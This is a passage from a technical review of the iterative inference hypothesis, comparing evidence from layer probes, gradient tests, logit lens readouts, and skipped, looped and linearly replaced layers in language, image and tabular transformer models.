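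A language model can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs while improving on familiar ones. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) further trained the 12-layer language model GPT-2 Small on sequences that count up by a fixed step and wrap around at 13. The model had to predict the tenth number. The unfamiliar test sequences wrapped around at other numbers. The researchers read a prediction from each layer and estimated the mutual information between that layer's representation and the correct answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

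| Layer | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated information | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy on familiar sequences | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 72.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar sequences | 1.5% | 40.7% | 42.0% | 56.9% | 42.9% | 41.4% |

Chang and colleagues call the peak in information the generalization ridge, and believe that later layers shift from general rules to memorised patterns. The accuracies support part of this account, because from layer 10 to layer 11 accuracy rises to 100% on the familiar sequences and falls by 14 percentage points on the unfamiliar ones. The information estimate fits less well. It doesn't change between those layers, and it halves at layer 12, where accuracy barely changes.

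Layer 12 yields the right answer for every familiar sequence, so it must contain all the information about those answers, and the fall in the estimate there cannot reflect a loss of information for these sequences. The estimate depends on distances between vectors after they are scaled to length 1, so a large offset shared by all the original vectors would lower it, just as it lowers the cosine gap.

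### More layers than the task needs

Having more layers than a task needs can also make progress stall. Chang and colleagues varied the number of layers in GPT-2 Small on a task about family relations. The estimated information peaked before the last layer only in networks above a certain depth, while in shallower ones it rose all the way to the last layer.

Masarczyk and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers. They use the term "tunnel" for the late layers that contribute little to accuracy, and define its start as the layer where a linear probe first reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. The table shows that layer for three networks. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

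| Network | Layers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| VGG-19 (convolutional, no residual connections) | 19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet34 (residual) | 34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

In deeper versions of the fully connected network, the tunnel still started at layer 4, so all the extra layers became part of it. Tasks with more classes generally needed more layers before the tunnel, but adding training images made little difference. Widening the VGG networks could shorten the part before the tunnel by one layer, but widening ResNet34 had no consistent effect.

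In ResNet34, where the tunnel starts depends on the accuracy threshold used to define it. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 95% to 98% of the final accuracy moves the start from layer 20 to layer 29, while in VGG-19 it stays at layer 7. Accuracy therefore keeps rising over more of the depth in ResNet34. On CIFAR-100, ResNet34 has only a short tunnel at either threshold.

Layers in a tunnel differ from random layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial values, accuracy fell sharply, even though training had changed those weights relatively little. Random layers would mix the classes that earlier layers had separated, while trained ones keep them linearly separable and make each class more compact. A tunnel layer can therefore be necessary for the output without adding anything that a linear probe could not already extract from earlier layers.

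Tabular models may well have tunnels, because they apply all their layers to every table, however well the original columns already separate the classes. In TabPFN v2, the separation gap generally kept rising after layer 5, although decoders at that layer already matched the full model on small tables. The later layers may therefore mainly be tightening the classes. If so, the gap should keep rising after predictions stop improving, and predictions should stop improving at an earlier layer on easy tables than on hard ones.

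## Direct tests: loss gradients, and layers that are skipped, repeated or reused

According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer's update improves a prediction. Separation gaps and probe transfer describe the representations that layers produce, but researchers can test the hypothesis more directly by checking whether updates reduce the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises), or by removing, repeating and replacing layers.

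### Why an update should point against the gradient

Greff and colleagues proposed the iterative inference hypothesis at a conference in 2017, and Jastrzębski and colleagues gave it a mathematical form a year later.

Suppose the network's output step reads a representation h directly, and call the resulting loss L(h). The gradient ∇L(h) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a layer adds a small update F(h), the new loss is approximately:

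L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h)

The dot product is negative when the update points more against the gradient than along it. If we apply the formula to each layer in turn, the final loss is roughly the loss at an early layer plus the sum of these dot products. Training reduces the final loss, so it favours updates with negative dot products.

The approximation works only for small updates. For example, suppose there are two classes and the representation is a single score s for the correct one, with loss ln(1 + e^(−s)). At s = 0, the loss is 0.693 and its gradient is −0.5.

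| Update added to the score | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate change in loss | −0.100 | −0.500 | −2.000 |
| Actual change in loss | −0.095 | −0.380 | −0.675 |

The argument also constrains only the sum over layers, so a single layer could raise the loss while building a feature, as long as later layers lower it by more.

### What the gradients show

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the cosine between each block's update and the loss gradient. The average was negative for every block, and most negative for the later blocks of the deeper networks. In two of the networks, the first few blocks added updates up to twice as long as the representation, while later blocks added much smaller updates. Removing the first block from either network ruined its accuracy, but removing a later one usually made little difference.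 They concluded that early layers learn new representations and later ones refine them.

In the other two networks, extra layers between stages change the size of the representation. No single block was as important in these networks, so the extra layers probably do much of the representation learning.

The late blocks mostly affected borderline images. In the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, Jastrzębski and colleagues followed images whose classification would flip if a probability changed by less than 10%. The next block corrected many of them but raised the loss on images that the network already classified correctly. Loss on the training images fell at each of these blocks, but loss on the test images rose after the last one. So even in the blocks that best fit the hypothesis, an update does not improve every prediction.

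Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens (words or word fragments). At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but chance would produce much smaller values. Only 5% of pairs of random vectors with as many coordinates as these gradients (8.4 million) have a cosine below −0.0006.

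However, a cosine of −0.05 means the update is at about 93° to the gradient, so about 99.75% of its squared length lies in directions that do not affect the loss to first order. That part could prepare features for later layers, cancel the output of earlier layers or do nothing useful. The updates in Pythia reliably reduce the loss, but this may not be most of what they do.

The result also depends on how researchers compute the gradient. In the derivation, the output step takes the middle representation directly as input. The usual method, backpropagation, instead traces a change through the remaining layers. With the backpropagated gradient, almost any useful layer has a negative cosine, including one that only prepares a feature for a later layer.

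The three-slot network from the beginning shows the difference. Its output step reads only slot three. The first layer's score for round outlines is in slot one and has no direct effect on the loss, so the dot product is zero. But the third layer uses slot one to compute the car score, so backpropagation gives slot one a gradient, and the first layer's update points against it. The network therefore passes the backpropagation test even though it never refines a prediction.

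Jastrzębski and colleagues also ran the stricter test, attaching the classifier directly to the blocks in the last stage of each network, where the sizes match. The cosine was negative there too. One of their networks has a single stage of ten blocks, so the test covers that whole network.

Balef and colleagues did not include a gradient test in their study of tabular models. The derivation also fits four of their six models less well, because each layer in those models rescales the running total after adding to it.

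### One readout for every layer

Predictions read from a language model's middle layers generally improve with depth. Belrose and colleagues found this using a separate translator for each layer. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Mannering and colleagues (2024) also report that the loss falls along the residual stream, which they interpret as support for iterative inference.

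But if each layer has its own readout, any sequence of increasingly useful features would make accuracy rise with depth. An image network might compute edges, then curves, then wheels. A new classifier trained on each layer would do better with wheels than with edges, even if no layer before the last contained a guess about the class. A single readout that works at every layer and becomes more accurate with depth would be better evidence for iterative inference. It would also match Greff and colleagues' condition that a unit stands for the same quantity throughout.

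This test can be too strict, because a network could refine one prediction while gradually rotating the coordinates that contain it, and a fixed readout would then fail in the early layers. Translators correct for such rotations, but they can also combine features that do not yet form a prediction. Testing each translator on other layers is a compromise. In Pythia 12B, translators usually worked almost as well on nearby layers but less well on distant ones. This suggests but does not establish that the prediction's format changes slowly across layers.

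#### Fixed readouts in language models

The simplest fixed readout, called the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to the middle layers. It works reasonably well in GPT-2 but poorly in several other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read rather than a plausible next one.

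In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read short stories about a family and had to complete a sentence with the relationship between two of its members. Words for family relations became highly probable only about two-thirds of the way through the network. In some larger models, the right answer appeared several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones, as one would expect if the layers work towards an answer step by step.

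In the last layers of almost all the models, the probability of family words fell again and the predictions became less certain. Phi-4-Reasoning answered up to 50% of the hardest stories correctly at a middle layer but only 10% at the end, where it often predicted a blank line instead. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the prompt format differed from what the model was trained on. On this task, the results from a fixed readout therefore support steady refinement over only part of the network.

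#### Separate decoders in tabular models

Tabular models also need separate decoders for their early layers. Like Küken and colleagues, Balef and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer. In all six models, these decoders predicted well from an early layer onwards, although the model's original decoder still did poorly at that layer.

The separate decoders compute part of the prediction themselves. In TabPFN v2, each is a small nonlinear network with about 156,000 parameters, more than a quarter as many as a main layer. A good score at an early layer therefore shows that the representation contains the information needed for a prediction, but doesn't show that the main layers have already computed one.

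From the middle of the network onwards, the original decoder's AUC generally matched that of the separate decoders, but its balanced accuracy remained much lower until near the end. This can happen when the decoder ranks examples correctly but its probabilities are all too high or too low, because shifting all the scores by the same amount affects accuracy but not AUC.

A single readout can therefore rank the rows across roughly the second half of the network, so the evidence supports iterative inference more strongly there than in the early layers. But in TabPFN v2 and TabPFN-2.5, the original decoder kept improving for some layers after the separate decoders had levelled off. Those layers seem to convert an existing prediction into the form the original decoder needs, more than they improve it.

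### Skipping, repeating and swapping layers

Balef and colleagues also changed the order in which trained tabular models run their layers. The table compares the results with those expected if every layer made the same kind of small refinement.

| Change | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip one layer | Little harm anywhere | Great harm for early layers in most models, little or none for middle and late ones |
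| Repeat one layer | Similar or slightly better predictions | Slightly better predictions for certain layers in models such as LimiX-16M and TabPFN v1 |
| Swap two layers | Little harm | Substantial harm, especially in TabPFN v2 |

The middle and late layers fit the expected pattern when skipped, but not when swapped. Balef and colleagues suggest that some layers depend on the specific output of the layer before them. They also point out that a swap disturbs two layers at once, which makes recovery harder. Language models tolerate swaps better.

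Removing early layers affected TabICL and LimiX-2M less than it affected the other models. Both process the columns more thoroughly before the main layers. In the other models, the first layers may therefore mainly turn the encoded input into a form that later layers can use, which is representation learning rather than refinement. Belrose and colleagues likewise found that only the first layer of Pythia 6.9B was crucial, while removing any other layer barely affected its predictions.

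Skipping a layer should do little harm whether the layer makes a small, useful refinement or is useless. Robustness to skipping also fits another theory of residual networks, described by Jastrzębski and colleagues, in which the network acts like a large collection of shallower networks and removing one block disables only some of them. Repeating a layer is more informative, because neither of these alternative explanations gives a reason to expect that a second pass will help.

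Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained 110-layer image network 20 extra times. The representations grew out of control until the researchers scaled down the block's output. Training loss then fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, but test loss rose. Accuracy on the borderline test images, of which there were only about 51, rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of roughly five images. The block can keep refining representations for longer than it was trained to, but with little benefit for new images.

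#### Self-repair

Balef and colleagues tested whether later layers compensate for a missing one. They skipped a layer, then used the separate decoders to read a prediction after each remaining layer. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped at first and then recovered. This self-repair was especially clear in TabPFN v2. The models generally could not recover from losing the first layer.

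Balef and colleagues infer that the middle and late layers perform overlapping computations. That would fit iterative inference, since a process that keeps correcting an estimate should also correct a disturbance. But the initial drop may exaggerate the damage. If layer 6 is missing, layer 7 receives the output of layer 5, which layer 5's decoder could decode well. The decoder for layer 7 was trained only on representations from the intact network, so it may fail because the representations have changed form, even if they still contain the same information. Part of the recovery could then be a return to the usual form. Training new decoders on the damaged network would separate loss of information from change of form.

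### One block used six times

If layers repeat similar refinements, a network might need only one layer that it runs several times. Balef and colleagues tested this with nanoTabPFN, a small model similar to TabPFN v2. They trained three versions on artificial tables:

| Version | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate blocks | 3,717,514 | 62.3 hours |
| One block, used six times | 750,154 | 68.8 hours |
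| One block, used once | 750,154 | 11.9 hours |

The looped version performed almost as well as the one with six separate blocks, while the single block used once was clearly worse. The same happened on tasks with more than two classes and in regression. Looping reduced the number of parameters to about 20% of the original, but it saved no computation, because the model still ran six blocks.

The looped model also passes a version of the single-readout test, because its one decoder can produce a prediction after any pass without extra training for each depth. Balef and colleagues conclude that the model learns to refine its predictions iteratively, and that depth in tabular models mainly allows repeated computation instead of distinct transformations.

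The experiment shows that reusing one block is enough to reach this level of performance. The six-block model may still work differently, because the researchers trained the two models separately and its blocks could specialise. The models were also small and did not match TabPFN-2.5, so reuse might reduce performance more in a stronger model.

A looped block can carry out a different step on each pass, even though its weights stay the same, because its input changes. For example, it could compute the round-outline score while slot one is empty, the wheel score once slot one is full, and the car score once slots one and two are full. It would then behave like the three-slot network. The looped model's usable early predictions are stronger evidence against this possibility than its reuse of weights.

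Evidence also suggests that the blocks in ordinary tabular models are not interchangeable. When Cannistraci and Vogt kept one block of a trained model and ran it repeatedly in place of the others, it did not make up for the missing blocks.

Results for image networks are mixed. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with three stages, and within each stage all blocks from the fifth onwards shared the same weights. Simple sharing made the activations explode and worsened accuracy. They fixed most of this by giving each pass through the shared weights its own batch normalisation, which meant the passes were not fully identical.

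| Network | Parameters | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, separate blocks | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |
| 110 layers, shared blocks | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 38 layers, separate blocks | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |

On CIFAR-10, the shared network did better than a shallower network of the same size, but on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse. Separate weights at each depth still helped somewhat on both datasets.

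### Replacing blocks with a linear map

Cannistraci and Vogt first reported that a linear map could replace about 94% of a tabular model's blocks. In the full version of their paper, Cannistraci and Vogt raise this to 96%, or 23 of the 24 blocks of TabPFN-3, and test eight models on 171 classification datasets. They build the replacement as follows:

1. Run the complete model once on a table and record the representations just before and just after a series of consecutive blocks.
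2. Take up to 500 rows and find the matrix W and fixed vector b for which HW + b best predicts the later representations from the earlier ones, H.
3. Remove the blocks, put the map in their place and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Replacing half the blocks reduced the median AUC by at most 0.002 in every model. With only one block left, the median drop in AUC was at most 0.007 in TabPFN-3, TabICL and Orion-Bix. The average drop was 0.101 in TabPFN v2 and 0.052 in LimiX-16M. Both of these models keep a vector for each cell or small group of cells, and each has one block that is hard to replace with a map even when it is the only block replaced (the first in TabPFN v2 and the fourth in LimiX-16M).

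The replaced blocks do affect the predictions, since most models fell to chance when Cannistraci and Vogt removed the blocks without adding the map. But the blocks' combined effect on the rows of one table is close to linear. In models with one vector per row, the map treats each row separately, so the earlier argument applies and most of these blocks add no linearly readable feature that the prediction depends on.

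This does not show that a linear map could do the blocks' work from the start, because the researchers fit the map to representations that the full model has already computed for the same table. Suppose the original blocks compare the labelled rows and infer that income predicts repayment. The map can then copy the result by turning the income feature into a class score, without inferring the relationship from the rows.

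Two of their results fit this explanation. In an experiment with nanoTabPFN, fitting the map on 20 other artificial tables instead of the target table reduced the AUC to between 0.43 and 0.83. In TabPFN v2, keeping the first block and replacing the rest lowered AUC by 0.281, while keeping only the last block lowered it by 0.071. The fitted map can therefore do much of the first block's work, even though the model depends heavily on that work. Some maps do transfer, however. A map that replaced half of TabICL's blocks, fitted on one collection of hospital records, lowered AUC by only 0.004 on another collection with the same columns.

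Depth mattered more on some tasks than others. Keeping only one block tended to hurt performance more on larger datasets, and among models with one vector per row, the drop was largest on a task whose labels follow a logical rule. In regression, replacing half the blocks did little harm, but most models deteriorated sharply with only one block. TabPFN-3 lost 0.132 in R², the share of the variation that a model explains. The late blocks improve the order of the predicted values, a form of refinement that classification scores barely reflect.

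### Separation and information that the output may not use

If a layer widens the separation gap but removing it does little harm to performance, the model may not use the separation it adds. This seems to be true of the last layer of the tabular models in classification. Self-repair cannot explain the small effect, because there is no later layer to compensate for the removal.

A layer can increase the separation between classes without changing any predictions. For example, suppose the output step uses only the first of two coordinates, and a layer moves the class means from (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to (2, 3) and (−2, −3). The squared distance between the means rises from 16 to 52, but the output step doesn't use the coordinate that changed.

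The extra separation could also make predictions more confident without changing their order, which would leave the AUC the same. Balef and colleagues found that the last layers of TabPFN-2.5 were mainly responsible for how certain its predictions were. In the regression versions of the TabPFN models, the last layer did matter, possibly because the output step has to choose among up to 5,000 ranges of values.

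Probes have a similar limitation, because a probe can read information that the model does not use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. At each closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of the nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe used did not reduce the model's accuracy.

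By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered accuracy by only about one point. Further interventions suggested that the depth information helps direct attention, so the model may use it in a way that the first test did not detect.

Information can also become readable many layers before it affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model that infers from a conversation how expert its partner is. Probe accuracy for this was highest in the early layers and fell to near chance before the middle of the network. Inserting the difference between an expert and a novice partner at the layers where probes worked best barely changed a readout near the end. Inserting it after the midpoint had more than ten times the effect, with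 almost the whole difference carrying through to the readout.

This test used one model and artificial conversations, but it is a clear counterexample to the assumptions that information has its effect at the layer where a probe works best and that it stays equally readable in later layers. A different attribute, stated directly in the conversation, did remain readable throughout.

A similar delay occurs during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracked language models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the two largest, probes could read the relevant information almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps. Predictions based on the 12-billion-parameter model's output did not exceed an AUC of 0.9 until the last checkpoint. Changing the information inside the model had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. These delays are measured in training steps, so they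 do not show how many layers lie between where a probe can read information and where the model uses it.

A model can also use the predictions that are readable from its layers. Belrose and colleagues identified the directions that most influenced their translators' predictions and replaced the model's values in those directions with averages. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output. The same intervention in a tabular model, for example along the direction of a layer 5 probe, would show whether later layers depend on the class information that the probe finds.

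### An update rule under which margins grow

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, worked out how the computation in one simple kind of transformer makes class separation grow. They trained transformers with up to five layers to classify a new point using 64 labelled examples. Each point had seven features and belonged to one of three classes, and the rule for assigning classes changed from task to task.

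The trained weights looked disordered. Lutz and colleagues then trained a second version, randomly reordering the features and class labels before each layer and restoring the order afterwards. This should not affect the right answer, but it prevents the network from relying on arbitrary coordinates. The new weights had a simple pattern, and the two versions gave very similar probabilities (R² above 0.98, after averaging over training runs).

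Each point has a feature part x and a label part y. The label part of an example starts with a 1 for its class and 0 for the others, while that of the new point starts with only zeros. Every layer then does the following:

1. **Compare points.** The similarity of points i and j is α(xᵢ · xⱼ) + γ(yᵢ · yⱼ), so it depends on both features and labels. The label parts are first centred by subtracting their average over the classes.
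2. **Turn similarities into weights.** For each point, a softmax function converts its similarities to the labelled examples into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. **Update the features.** The layer averages the examples' feature parts with these weights, multiplies the average by α′ and adds it to x.
4. **Update the labels.** It does the same with the centred label parts, using γ′ instead of α′.

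The next layer repeats these steps with the updated points and its own values of α, γ, α′ and γ′. The new point has no label information at first, so its first weights depend only on its features. If it resembles examples of the correct class, it moves towards them and picks up their label. The label part then makes it more similar to that class in the next layer.

#### Why the classes separate

The calculation is simplest if labels dominate the comparison so strongly that each example averages only over its own class, with equal weights. A layer then adds α′ times the class mean m to every example in the class. This changes the class mean to (1 + α′)m and leaves the differences between examples in the class unchanged.

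With α′ = 0.08, the value in one of Lutz and colleagues' simulations, the distance between class means grows by 8% at each layer. The separation gap in squared distances grows by 17%, and separation fuzziness falls by 14%. If α′ is the same at every layer, fuzziness falls by a constant factor per layer, as in He and Su's law.

In this simplified case, the layers add no new feature. They strengthen an existing difference in the same direction, so a probe would transfer better from early to late layers than from late to early, purely because the later signal is stronger. The rule also meets the single-readout requirement, because the label part represents the same thing at every layer and accumulates evidence for each class. It is therefore an example of iterative inference that would produce a rising gap and asymmetric transfer without cumulative enrichment.

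For the new point, Lutz and colleagues define a margin Δ. It is the point's smallest dot product with an example of the correct class, minus its largest with an example of any other class. They prove that if labels dominate, the classes are well separated at the start and α is large enough, the margin after ℓ layers is at least:

Δ after ℓ layers ≥ (1 + α′)^ℓ × Δ at the start

After some initial layers, the lead of the correct class in the label part also grows exponentially.

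#### Limits of the rule

The theorem requires the new point to be more similar to every example of the correct class than to any example of another class. The main training tasks would rarely meet this condition, because they had no gap between the classes and included points close to the boundaries. The proof therefore explains how an existing margin grows but doesn't explain how the transformer classifies the hardest points.

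The rule is also an approximation. With two parameters for each weight matrix, it reproduces the original transformer's probabilities with an R² of about 0.9. Lutz and colleagues recovered the same form of rule when 30% of the labels were wrong, when each example's class depended on which of several centres was nearest, and when most examples had no label. All these tasks used artificial data.

Their transformers differ from the main tabular models in having one attention head per layer, no feedforward parts and no normalisation. Whether the main models use a similar rule is an open question. Cannistraci and Vogt found that attention in tabular models is spread widely over the rows, with 81% to 95% of the maximum possible entropy on average. This is compatible with attention that selects one class, because with 1,000 rows in two equal classes, attention spread evenly over a single class would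 have 90% of the maximum.
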